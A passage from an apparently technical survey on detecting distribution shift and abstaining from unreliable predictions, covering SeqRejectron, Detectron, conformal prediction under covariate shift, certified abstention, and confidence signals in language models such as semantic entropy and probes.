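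In SeqRejectron, the learner picks one policy that fits the expert's recorded actions and a small set of "validators", other policies that also fit them. It follows the first policy until a validator would act differently, and then stops. Applying Rejectron separately at each step would need data that grows with the square of the number of steps. SeqRejectron avoids this growth by evaluating the whole sequence up to the first disagreement, provided the total penalty for mistakes is limited. The number of validators it needs doesn't depend on the length of the task.

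In the experiments, an expert took over whenever the learner stopped. The learner trained on 30 demonstrations, and the new environment was either a harder mode of an Atari game or a simulated machine with a heavier pendulum or weaker motors. The table shows how far the combined system closed the performance gap between the learner alone and the expert.

| Task | Gap closed in the new environment | Handovers in the training environment |
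|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | 51% | 1.6% |

Handing over at the first step of every episode would close the whole gap, so the first column is informative only alongside the second. The experiments used an approximation of SeqRejectron because the exact version space is too large to search. Choosing the validators carefully made a clear difference only for the pendulum, where it left 0.2% of the gap, compared with 27% for a random set of the same size. In the other four tasks, random sets did about as well.

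Whether the validators could disagree in the new environment mattered more. In BipedalWalker, policies trained on resampled demonstrations closed only 16% of the gap, while policies trained to disagree in the new environment closed 51%. Resampling varies only what already varies in the training data, which excludes features such as the symptom that no training patient had. The method did not help a walker that was shoved once at the start, because its later situations resembled those in training.

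Goel and colleagues note that recordings of an expert in the new environment may not exist before deployment. They also assume that the expert can take over at any moment without penalty. The guarantee limits stopping only in the training environment, so after a large shift the learner may stop in almost every episode.

### Disagreement as an alarm

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) lists three practical obstacles to using Rejectron. It handles only two classes, its artificial data set grows with the square of the training set's size, and nothing prevents the rivals from overfitting. The paper's method, Detectron, trains rivals that can choose among many classes. It gives each target input a small weight instead of copying the training data, and stops training a rival if its accuracy on held-out source data falls by more than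 5%.

Detectron mainly tests whether a whole batch has shifted in a harmful way. It trains up to five rival classifiers in sequence, each to disagree with the model on the inputs where all earlier rivals still agreed with it. It then repeats the procedure on 100 batches of fresh source data. If the rivals disagree with the model more often on the new batch than on 95% of the source batches, Detectron raises an alarm. This comparison is necessary because rivals trained for too long disagree with the model on nearly every input, even without a shift.

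*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces a newer alarm, D3M. It draws rival classifiers at random from a probability distribution over the last layer of a network and uses the one that disagrees most. This avoids training new rivals for each batch, and the user doesn't need the training data after deployment. The table shows how often each method detected three real shifts, with the false alarm rate set to 5%. The "best older method" is the best of seven others in each case.

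| Shift | Batch size | Detectron | D3M | Best older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 10 | 97% | 89% | 42% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 50 | 96% | 99% | 89% |
| Newly collected CIFAR-10 photos | 10 | 37% | 40% | 33% |
| Newly collected CIFAR-10 photos | 50 | 83% | 74% | 74% |
| Heart patients from other countries | 10 | 24% | 38% | 15% |
| Heart patients from other countries | 50 | 82% | 69% | 98% |

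Disagreement helps most with very small batches. For the heart patients, an ordinary classifier trained to separate source from target did better with 50 inputs. A version of Detectron based on how uncertain the rivals' combined prediction is detected that shift every time with 50 inputs and 45% of the time with 10. (The D3M figures are averages over only those runs whose false alarm rate stayed within the limit, which may flatter it.)

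Detectron's rivals can also help identify the single inputs a model gets wrong. On the CIFAR photos, as Ginsberg and colleagues added rivals, the model's accuracy rose on the images where every rival still agreed with it, both with and without a shift. The images on which rivals disagreed with it early were therefore more likely to be its errors. But this result comes from one pair of data sets, and it carries no guarantee because the theory doesn't cover networks whose training stops early.

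Tracking disagreement can also avoid false alarms about harmless shifts. Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on a model that predicts whether hospital patients will die within 14 days. The model's performance barely changed over several years of data from 2017 onwards, and D3M raised no alarm, while measures of distance between the old and new patients raised many. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in patients over 85, its performance fell, and D3M detected the change more often as the share of older patients grew.

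An alarm that monitors a model across a whole hospital can miss a problem that affects only some patients. *Predictive Performance Precision Analysis in Medicine* (2025) introduces MED3pa, which estimates the model's confidence for each patient and uses a decision tree to find groups, or "profiles", with low confidence. In one test, keeping only the most confident 93% of predictions raised sensitivity, the share of true cases the model detects, by 14.3%.

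*Diagnosing Low-Confidence Patient Profiles via Localized Harmful Covariate Shift Detection*, by Olivier Lefebvre and others, combines the two methods by running Detectron separately within each low-confidence profile. The researchers introduced artificial shifts in age, sex and race into intensive-care data. The age shift was undetectable across all patients together, but Detectron found it in specific profiles where the model performed poorly. It detected the sex and race shifts in so many profiles that the results were little help in finding the patients most affected.

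## Conformal prediction: guarantees for a group and for one example

PQ learning and the stricter agreement rule both assume that the true rule belongs to a known class of classifiers. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s, does not need this assumption. It works with any trained model and turns each answer into a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, called the coverage, such as 90%.

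The simplest version, split conformal prediction, needs some labelled examples that the model did not train on, called calibration examples. It works as follows:

1. Choose a score that is high when a label fits the model's prediction badly. If the model predicts a number, the score can be the gap between the label and the prediction. If it predicts a class, the score can be 1 minus the probability the model gives that class.
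2. Compute the score of the correct label for each of the n calibration examples.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off. Here 1 − α is the desired coverage. If the position is greater than n, the cut-off is infinite.
4. For a new input, output every label whose score is at or below the cut-off.

Suppose there are four calibration examples with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the desired coverage is 80%. The position is 0.8 × 5 = 4, so the cut-off is the fourth-smallest score, which is 4. If the model predicts 20 for a new input, the set runs from 16 to 24.

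If the new example comes from the same population as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the five scores. It has a 20% chance of ranking above all four calibration scores, so the set has an 80% chance of containing the correct label. This holds even for a bad model, but a bad model has high calibration scores and therefore produces large sets.

The satellite image classifier gave forest a probability of 0.84, field 0.11 and water 0.04, so their scores are 0.16, 0.89 and 0.96. A cut-off of 0.5 gives the set {forest}, and a cut-off of 0.9 gives {forest, field}.

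Even when coverage over all inputs is 90%, the sets with a single label can be right less than 90% of the time, so it is a mistake to act only on those sets and treat them as 90% reliable. Suppose that 50 of 100 images get a set with all three labels, which can't be wrong, and the other 50 get a single label, which is wrong for 10 of them. The coverage is 90%, but only 80% of the single-label answers are right.

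The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With only four calibration examples, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all four scores fall in the lower half of the population's scores, in which case the coverage for new inputs is below 50%. More calibration data makes this much less likely. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives a bound that implies that with 1,000 examples and a target of 90%, the coverage is at least 86.1% for 95% of calibration sets.

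### Weighting for covariate shift

If the mix of inputs changes, the new score is no longer equally likely to take each rank. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee by weighting each calibration example by its density ratio, w. Calibration example i then gets the share

w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)),

where x is the new input. The new input gets the share w(x) divided by the same sum. Its score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. The cut-off is the lowest score at which the running total of the shares reaches the desired coverage.

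Here are the four calibration scores again, each with a weight of 1, for two different new inputs.

| Score | Share, new input of weight 1 | Running total | Share, new input of weight 6 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Infinite | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

For the input with weight 1, the total reaches 0.8 at a score of 4, so the cut-off is the same as without weighting. For the input with weight 6, the total reaches only 0.4 at a score of 4, so the cut-off is infinite and the set contains every possible value. Such a set gives no information about the label, so returning it is in practice the same as refusing to predict.

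A prediction set at 80% coverage is finite only if the calibration weights add up to at least four times the weight of the new input. The multiple rises to nine at 90% coverage and 19 at 95%. An input of weight 6 therefore needs at least 24, 54 or 114 calibration examples of weight 1. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) discusses an example with a density ratio of about 21 in one region. A finite set at 90% coverage there would need a total calibration weight of about 189.

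These refusals follow the density principle and have the same weakness as other measures of distance. For the images stamped "2025" and "2026", the density ratio is infinite for every target image, so the method gives each one an infinite set even though the model ignores the stamp.

Users rarely know the density ratios, but they can estimate them with a classifier trained to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of coming from the target, the input's weight is p/(1 − p). The weights only need to be correct up to a constant factor, because that factor cancels out in the shares.

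Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings. They resampled the test data to create a covariate shift and aimed for 90% coverage. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary split conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted examples on average. Weighting raised average coverage to 90.8% with the true density ratios and 91.0% with estimated ones.

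Coverage varied more from split to split with weighting, because uneven weights reduce the effective number of calibration examples. A common estimate of this number is (Σw)²/Σw². In the earlier two-group example, with weights of 5/9 and 5, the estimate is only about 36 for a hundred calibration examples.

### What estimated weights cost

The wing data was an easy test because it had only five features and its density ratio had exactly the form that one of the two classifiers assumed. Estimated weights did much worse in the experiments in *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Meghrazi and Li, 2026). Backward conformal prediction fixes the size of the set instead of its coverage, and estimates how often sets of that size miss the correct label. This suits, for example, a doctor who has time to consider only two diagnoses.

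Meghrazi and Li extend the method to covariate shift by weighting the calibration examples. The more precise of their two main estimates is usually the weighted share of calibration examples that the sets miss, so errors in the weights matter only if they change this share. Suppose the sets miss 10 of 100 calibration examples, and inputs like these 10 are three times as common in the target. If the weights average 1, the correct estimate is 10 × 3/100 = 30%. If the estimated weight of these inputs is 2 instead of 3, the estimate is 20%, however accurate the other 90 weights are.

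One experiment used measurements of dry beans, with a shift towards beans that the model found hard to classify. Each set contained one label.

| Source of the weights | Estimated miss rate, milder shift | Estimated miss rate, stronger shift |
|---|---|---|
| True density ratios | 26.8% | 38.6% |
| Classifier using the beans' 16 features | 19.3% | 30.5% |
| The same classifier after calibration | 15.3% | 27.7% |
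| Classifier using the model's sorted scores | 31.6% | 40.0% |
| *True miss rate* | *27.4%* | *40.6%* |

Calibrating the domain classifier brought the weights closer to the true density ratios on average across all beans. But it made the estimate worse, because the estimate depends on the total weight of the missed beans.

Weighted split conformal prediction had the same problem. Its miss rate never exceeded the chosen level by more than 0.2 percentage points with the true density ratios, but exceeded it by up to 16.4 points under the shift towards hard beans when the weights were estimated from the features.

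In the table, the classifier that used only the model's sorted scores did much better. But the experimenters had defined this shift by the model's uncertainty, which is computed from those scores. On corrupted photos, where the true density ratios are unknown, the estimates based on sorted scores were too low in 62 of 90 settings. The model tends to miss more often on a corrupted photo than on a clean one with the same scores. A covariate shift in the photos can therefore be a concept shift in the scores, which weighting based on the scores alone cannot correct.

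### Why no method can promise coverage at every input

Even with perfect weights, the guarantee holds only on average over the target domain. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predicted ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but never for patients under 25, if those patients make up 5% of the total and the ranges are always right for everyone else.

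A patient would prefer coverage at each input,

P( Y ∈ C(x) | X = x ) ≥ 1 − α for every x,

where C(x) is the set for input x. Vovk and, independently of any particular model, Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved that no useful method can guarantee this for every possible population.

The proof uses two populations that are identical except in a small region around an input x, which contains one person in a million. In the second population, everyone in this region has the label y. A training set of 1,000 people has a 99.9% chance of including nobody from the region, so the training data will almost always look the same in both populations, and the method must treat x the same way in both. To achieve 90% coverage at x in the second population, the set for x must contain y at least 90% of the time. It must therefore contain y about as often in the first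 population too. The same argument applies to every other label.

If a method guarantees 90% coverage at each input and there are ten classes, its sets must contain at least nine labels on average. If the label is a number, the set must be infinitely long at least 90% of the time. A useless method meets the requirement exactly by ignoring the input and outputting every label 90% of the time and no label the other 10%.

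The argument fails if the same inputs occur repeatedly. A form with three yes-or-no questions can produce only eight different inputs, so a hospital can collect enough cases of each. The argument also fails if the labels are known to change smoothly with the input, because nearby cases then provide evidence about x. Lei and Wasserman's own method uses this smoothness to approach coverage at each input as the data grow, but it can't guarantee that coverage for any fixed amount of data.

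Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could meet a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. One way is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fall in a single group that makes up 10% of the population, its miss rate is 0.5%/10% = 5%. If the errors follow a bell curve, the resulting intervals are about 43% wider than ordinary 95% intervals.

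They proved that essentially no method can do better if the guarantee must cover groups of any shape. A limited amount of data can't rule out that the label is a deterministic but very irregular function of the input. In that case, the prediction set for each input would either always contain the label or always miss it, and one could define a group that includes all the missed inputs.

### Guarantees for chosen groups

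Conformal prediction can give a guarantee for each group if the groups are chosen in advance. The simplest approach is to calibrate separately within each group. Vovk tested this on 4,601 messages, with an allowed error rate of 5%. Ordinary split conformal prediction missed the correct label for an average of 3.6% of legitimate emails and 9.1% of spam. With separate calibration, the error rate was about 5.1% for both. Because a new message's label is unknown, the method compares its score for "spam" with the scores of the calibration spam, and its score for "legitimate email" with those of the legitimate calibration emails. Vovk suggests having at least about 100 examples in a typical group.

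Groups often overlap, as a patient can be both a woman and over 80. Barber and colleagues compute a cut-off for each group and use the highest one among the patient's groups. This guarantees coverage in every listed group of sufficient size, but it can make the sets larger than necessary.

Their method also works for groups of similar patients, such as everyone within some distance of a given patient, if there are far fewer features than patients. They prove that, for a slightly stronger form of the guarantee, no method can do better than aiming for 99.5% overall when there are 1,000 patients and at least 2,001 features, because the groups are then too flexible.

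*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, proposed by Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès, that handles overlapping groups without always using the highest cut-off. The cut-off is a base value plus an adjustment for each group the input belongs to. For 90% coverage, the method chooses the base value and adjustments to minimise a penalty, to which each score above its cut-off adds 0.9 times the gap and each score below adds 0.1 times the gap.

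Raising one group's adjustment slightly lowers the loss by 0.9 per unit for each member whose score is above the cut-off and raises it by 0.1 per unit for each member whose score is below. The two effects balance when nine times as many scores are below as above, which means 90% coverage. Every group has its own adjustment, so this balance holds in all of them at once. To make the guarantee exact, the method includes the new input in the calculation and repeats the calculation for each candidate label.

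The same idea can be written as a condition on the sets, which *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) uses to describe how to get partly around the impossibility result:

E[ h(X) × (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α)) ] = 0.

Here 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 if the set contains the label and 0 if it doesn't. If h is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, the condition means that coverage in the group is exactly 1 − α. If h is a density ratio, the condition means that coverage is 1 − α in the corresponding target domain. Imposing the condition for every h would again require coverage at each input, so the user has to choose which functions to include.

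### Which group does one patient belong to?

Suppose a hospital checks how often its prediction sets have been right for patients like an 85-year-old woman. These figures are invented.

| Group | Past cases | Sets that contained the correct label | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 5,000 | 90% | 0.4 points |
| Women | 2,500 | 93% | 0.5 points |
| Patients over 80 | 300 | 82% | 2.2 points |
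| Women over 80 | 40 | 70% | 7.2 points |

She belongs to all four groups, and each figure is correct for its group. Choosing which figure to apply to her is what philosophers call the reference-class problem. Narrower groups resemble her more closely but contain fewer cases. The narrowest group contains only her, so the hospital has no past cases from it, which is why no method can guarantee coverage at each input.

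The per-example reliability r(x) has the same ambiguity, because it depends on what the user knows about the input. If the hospital learns that the patient also has diabetes, r(x) can change even though neither she nor the model's answer has changed. A more detailed description is usually more useful if there are enough data to estimate r(x) for it, but no calculation can show that the description is complete.

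Certifying many groups also takes many labels. *Available Guardrails* studies certified abstention, in which a statistical test on fresh labelled examples must show that enough of a selective classifier's accepted answers are right. Unlike coverage, this guarantee applies directly to the answers the system gives. With a 90% accuracy target and a 5% chance of a false certificate, a group with no observed errors needs at least 29 accepted examples, because 0.9²⁹ is just below 0.05.

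Real systems make errors, so they need more labelled answers. If 5% of a group's accepted answers are wrong, it takes 179 labelled answers to have an 80% chance of certifying the group. Certifying 50 groups together takes 450 per group, or 22,500 in total. If the true error rate is 9%, just below the limit, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407.

Merging groups reduces the number of labels needed, but the groups that are easiest to certify may not be the ones that matter to users. In one of the paper's experiments, a system sorted requests to an assistant by what the user wanted, and the requests came from 18 scenarios. Allowing groups to merge only within a scenario reduced the share of requests the system could answer with a certificate by 17 to 25 percentage points.

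### Grouping inputs by reliability

Another option is to group inputs by r(x) itself. Zhou and colleagues do this with an assessor (they call it an audit model), a second model that predicts whether the first will succeed on a given input. Their method needs a small set of labelled examples from the target domain. They train the assessor on half of these to predict whether the original model was right on each example, and use the other half for conformal calibration. Because the calibration examples come from the target domain, the coverage guarantee holds on average under any shift between source and target, including concept shift.

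In the simplest version, for two classes, the assessor's estimate replaces the model's own confidence. If the model answers "tumour" and the assessor estimates a 70% chance that it is right, the new probabilities are 0.7 for tumour and 0.3 for no tumour. If the assessor's estimate is 20%, they are 0.2 and 0.8, so "no tumour" becomes the more probable answer. Another version uses the approach of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès to guarantee coverage separately for inputs above and below chosen levels of estimated reliability.

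Zhou and colleagues tested both on tissue slides, with 90% of target images from the hospital that supplied the training data and 10% from another. With 200 to 2,000 labelled target images, every method reached 90% coverage on average. Ordinary conformal prediction covered far fewer of the images on which the model was unreliable, while the assessor-based methods covered more of these with prediction sets of similar size. Retraining the original model on the same labels produced unnecessarily large sets that did little to separate reliable from unreliable cases.

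This comparison also depends on a choice of reference class. The true r(x) of a slide is unknown, so the researchers estimated it as the model's accuracy on the 50 most similar images in a separate set of 5,000 labelled ones. They used these labels only for evaluation, but a hospital would need a similar set to check the method this way.

The guarantee for unreliable inputs also weakens quickly if the assessor makes mistakes. Zhou and colleagues prove that coverage among inputs whose true reliability is below a given level is at least

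1 − α − (1 + α) × (share of all inputs on the wrong side of the level) / (share of all inputs truly below it).

Suppose 10% of inputs are below the level and the assessor puts 2% of all inputs on the wrong side of it. With a target of 90%, the guaranteed minimum coverage is 0.9 − 1.1 × 0.02/0.10 = 68%. Actual coverage may be much higher, but a user can't calculate this minimum without knowing the assessor's errors.

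### Certified abstention with out-of-scope requests

*Available Guardrails* also tests what happens to a certificate when the target domain changes. A classifier sorts requests to an assistant into known types, but about 6% of requests in the original pool were out of scope, meaning they fit none of the types. When the researchers raised this share to 30% without changing the thresholds, 75.3% of the accepted answers were right, well below the 90% target.

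They then reweighted the calibration data and chose new thresholds. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the same strategy for conformal prediction, with weights that can correct for changes in the frequency of labels as well as inputs. If 6.25% of calibration requests are out of scope, raising their share to 30% means giving each one a weight of 0.30/0.0625 = 4.8 and each of the others a weight of 0.70/0.9375 ≈ 0.75.

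| Method | Accepted answers that were right | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Estimated weights | 86.7% | 68.7% |

The exact weights restored the guarantee, but the system refused more than half of the requests. With weights estimated by a domain classifier, it answered many more but missed the 90% target. Out of 1,000 requests, it would give about 90 wrong answers, compared with about 30 with exact weights. A user without labels from the target distribution would see the higher answer rate but would not know that the guarantee had failed.

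### When only the correct answers change

Reweighting can't correct a pure concept shift. Suppose a bank's assistant sends messages about lost cards to the card department, and the bank then makes the fraud department responsible for lost cards. Customers still send the same messages at the same rate, so every density ratio is 1 and reweighting has no effect.

More generally, a method that uses only inputs can't detect a change in the correct answers if the inputs keep the same distribution. Distances from the training data, confidence scores and disagreements between classifiers are all calculated from the inputs and the old training data, so their distributions stay the same too. An alarm that goes off for 5% of batches before the change will still go off for 5% of batches after it. A single message also gets the same answer and the same reliability score as before, even though the answer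 is now wrong.

Inputs and labels often change together. If customers also start to describe lost cards differently, an alarm may detect the new wording, but you can't tell from the wording whether the correct department has changed.

Fresh labels can reveal the change, but they may not make the system usable again. The experiments in *Available Guardrails* simulated concept shift by turning some of the classifier's confident correct answers into errors. After recalibration, the system answered only about half of the requests at a severity of 5% and none at 10%. Stricter thresholds normally remove errors because wrong answers tend to have lower scores. Here the new errors were among the highest-scoring answers, and if a tenth of those are wrong, no threshold can bring the error rate safely below 10%.

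Small changes also take many labels to detect. Among 100 labelled answers, an increase in the error rate from 5% to 7.5% adds 2.5 errors on average, about as much as the count varies by chance. A single test with a 5% false alarm rate needs about 540 labelled answers to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase. Continuous monitoring is harder because repeated tests give more chances for false alarms, so each test has to be stricter. The study's monitor labelled 5% of requests and checked for a change at 40 points. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a concept shift of 2.5% only 11.3% of the time.

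## Language models' own signs that an answer is wrong

People ask language models about so many subjects that nobody can collect fresh labels for all of them. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested whether labels from one unfamiliar kind of question help with another. They trained a version of BERT on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles. The model answered each question by picking out a stretch of words from a passage. Half the test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other collections, which included news and trivia questions.

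The model answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, and between 18% and 48% of those in each of the other collections. Its softmax confidence was lower on the unfamiliar questions, but not by enough to match the drop in accuracy. At a confidence of 0.6, about 80% of its SQuAD answers were right, compared with about 45% of its other answers. A single confidence threshold therefore accepts too many answers to unfamiliar questions.

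Kamath and colleagues added a calibrator, a small classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is right. It uses seven numbers: the length of the passage, the length of the answer, and the model's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 questions from one unfamiliar collection, then tested it on a mixture of SQuAD questions and questions from a different unfamiliar collection. The table shows averages over all 20 pairings of training and test collections.

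| Method | Questions answered at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.2% |
| Softmax confidence, with the unfamiliar questions added to the model's own training | 51.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and one unfamiliar collection | 56.1% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% |

Softmax confidence did slightly worse here than answering every SQuAD question and refusing all others, a rule that would answer 50% of the questions at 81% accuracy. The calibrator achieved more than two-thirds of its gain without any unfamiliar questions. Passage length was its most useful feature after the probabilities, and passage lengths differ greatly between collections, so the calibrator probably works partly by detecting which collection a question comes from. It had almost no advantage over softmax confidence when all the test questions came from SQuAD or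 when none did.

### Token probability

Current language models write free text instead of choosing an answer from a passage. They produce it in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and compute a probability for each one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an answer with three tokens of probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a probability of about 0.68.

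Scoring an answer by the probability the model assigns to it requires no labels and almost no extra computation, but these probabilities aren't available for many commercial models. Longer answers also get lower scores, as do answers that the model could word in several ways, since it divides its probability among the wordings.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, measured how well this score ranks answers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is random. On datasets with short answers, it averaged 0.57 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.64 for Gemma 2 9B. On long answers and summaries, it averaged −0.01 and −0.10, no better than chance.

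The score can be useless for very small models, even when their answers are short. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found that these models often skip reasoning and answer in a few tokens, each with a probability above 0.999, even when the answer is wrong.

### Stated confidence

Another option is to ask the model for its confidence as a number, which is possible with any commercial product. But small models (3 to 9 billion parameters) state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026).

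ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 larger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score,

Brier = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²,

where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% gives an average of 0.1875.

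Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) scores, both 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.143, so its stated confidence helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. But five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

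Calibration also depended on the kind of question. Nearly all the models were well calibrated on mathematics. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about physical scenes and about which word appears at a given position in a book, but slightly underconfident on unknowable questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A user who has checked a model's stated confidence on one subject can't assume it is as well calibrated on another.

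### A third of the frames

Confidence should also fall when a model has too little information to answer. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model answered each question once with up to 18 frames from the video and once with only six. With six frames, its average stated confidence fell from 0.832 to 0.804, but the average token probability of its chosen option, obtained with a separate prompt, rose from 0.870 to 0.876. Ortiz concludes that the model does not recognize when it lacks the knowledge to answer.

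The results support a milder conclusion, because a reliability score should follow accuracy, not the number of frames, and accuracy fell only a little. The error rate rose by 3.8 points, from 23.6% to 27.4%, while stated confidence fell by 2.8 points. At a fixed confidence threshold of 0.71, the answer rate dropped from 63.7% to 53.7%, and the error rate among accepted answers stayed at about 9%. In Ortiz's main example, the model answered correctly with a confidence of 1.00 when it had 18 frames and incorrectly with a confidence of 0.70 when it had six, so the threshold would have rejected the wrong answer.

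The evidence against using token probability to detect wrong answers is somewhat stronger. When Ortiz supplied frames from only the first half of each video, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability fell only from 0.871 to 0.861.

### Semantic entropy

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer when asked again. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary in meaning:

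1. Sample several answers to the same question, with some randomness.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. The usual test is whether a second language model judges that each answer implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" go into one group.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers in each group.

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* describes a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is B. Five samples from a very small model gave D, A, B, D and C. The shares are 0.4 for D and 0.2 for each of the others, so the entropy is 0.53 + 3 × 0.46 = 1.92 bits. Five identical answers would give 0 bits, and five different ones would give 2.32. Because 1.92 is above the system's threshold of 1.343 bits, the system passed the question to a larger model, which correctly answered B.

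Token probabilities gave no warning in this example, because their entropy was 0.000 bits when the model answered D. (A model that certain of D would give it almost every time, so the five samples presumably came from more random settings.)

Semantic entropy needs no training, but it does need a threshold. In *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining*, Zhou and Cheng (2025) measured a similar entropy for Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions from different subjects in TriviaQA. The distribution of entropy differed between subjects, so a threshold chosen to make the model refuse a tenth of the questions on one subject would make it refuse a different share on another.

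Errors are harder to detect in long texts, because one unsupported claim often leads to more. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) examined runs of consecutive unsupported claims by four models. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims in a run than on the first. There were nearly four times as many later claims as first ones, so sampling gives a weaker warning for most unsupported claims in these runs.

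### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes internally while it processes text. The simplest kind estimates the probability that an answer is right as

1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where h is the list of activations, and w and b are weights fitted on answers already labelled right or wrong. Because a probe requires labels, it can fail on questions unlike those it learned from.

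Stacey and colleagues trained more than 2,000 probes to measure this. The table shows the ranking scores of one of the most robust designs, a small neural network that reads a middle layer. The last row shows the scores for the probability of the whole answer, which needs no training.

| Training data for the probe | Llama, short answers | Gemma, short answers | Llama, long answers | Gemma, long answers |
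|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training data | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Several other datasets, from the same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| *Answer probability* | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

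For short answers, the probe did worse than answer probability on new datasets. For long answers, it was clearly useful only on the dataset it was trained on. These results depend partly on how the answers are graded. When a language model, rather than an automatic consistency score, graded the answers, the Llama probe kept about two-thirds of its performance on short answers after training on a different task. On long answers, it still scored no more than 0.14 on any new dataset.

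A probe can score well on familiar data but poorly when its training data comes from a different task. For Llama's short answers, a final-layer probe scored 0.54 on familiar data, close to the middle-layer probe's 0.63. After training on several datasets from a different task, the final-layer probe scored −0.14 and the middle-layer probe scored 0.35.

Probes trained separately on each dataset still work well, so the activations still contain the information. But the relationship between activations and correctness changes across datasets, which is a concept shift for the probe. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found that the directions separating right from wrong answers are nearly at right angles for different types of task. If a probe's weights w point along one of these directions, a change along another barely affects its score.

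Some probes transfer to new datasets. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) trained small nonlinear probes on TriviaQA alone and tested them on two other question-answering datasets with three models. These probes beat conventional ones in five of the six tests. But switching between question-answering datasets is a fairly small shift, and the comparison doesn't show that the probes predict correctness better than answer probability does. Broader training data also helps. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes trained on a single task failed on others, while training on more than 40 varied datasets improved the results.

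### Using distance to decide what to trust

Stacey and colleagues also combined the probe with answer probability. Their method measures how far each answer's activations lie from the probe's training data and gives answer probability more weight as that distance grows. For Llama's short answers, the combination scored 0.66 on familiar data, 0.61 after training on the mixture of other datasets, and 0.57 in the three harder settings, where it equalled answer probability alone. It did not help with long answers, for which answer probability is useless. It also ranks each answer within a batch, so it can't score answers one at a time as they arrive.

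Schmaltz (2026), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, builds distance into the confidence score itself. The method is for classification, such as deciding whether a review is positive, and adds a small network on top of a language model. It replaces softmax with

p_i = (2 + q)^(d·z_i) / Σ (2 + q)^(d·z_j).

- z_i is the raw output for class i, as in softmax.
- q measures similarity. Starting from the nearest training example, it counts how many in a row the model classified correctly and put in the same class as the new input.
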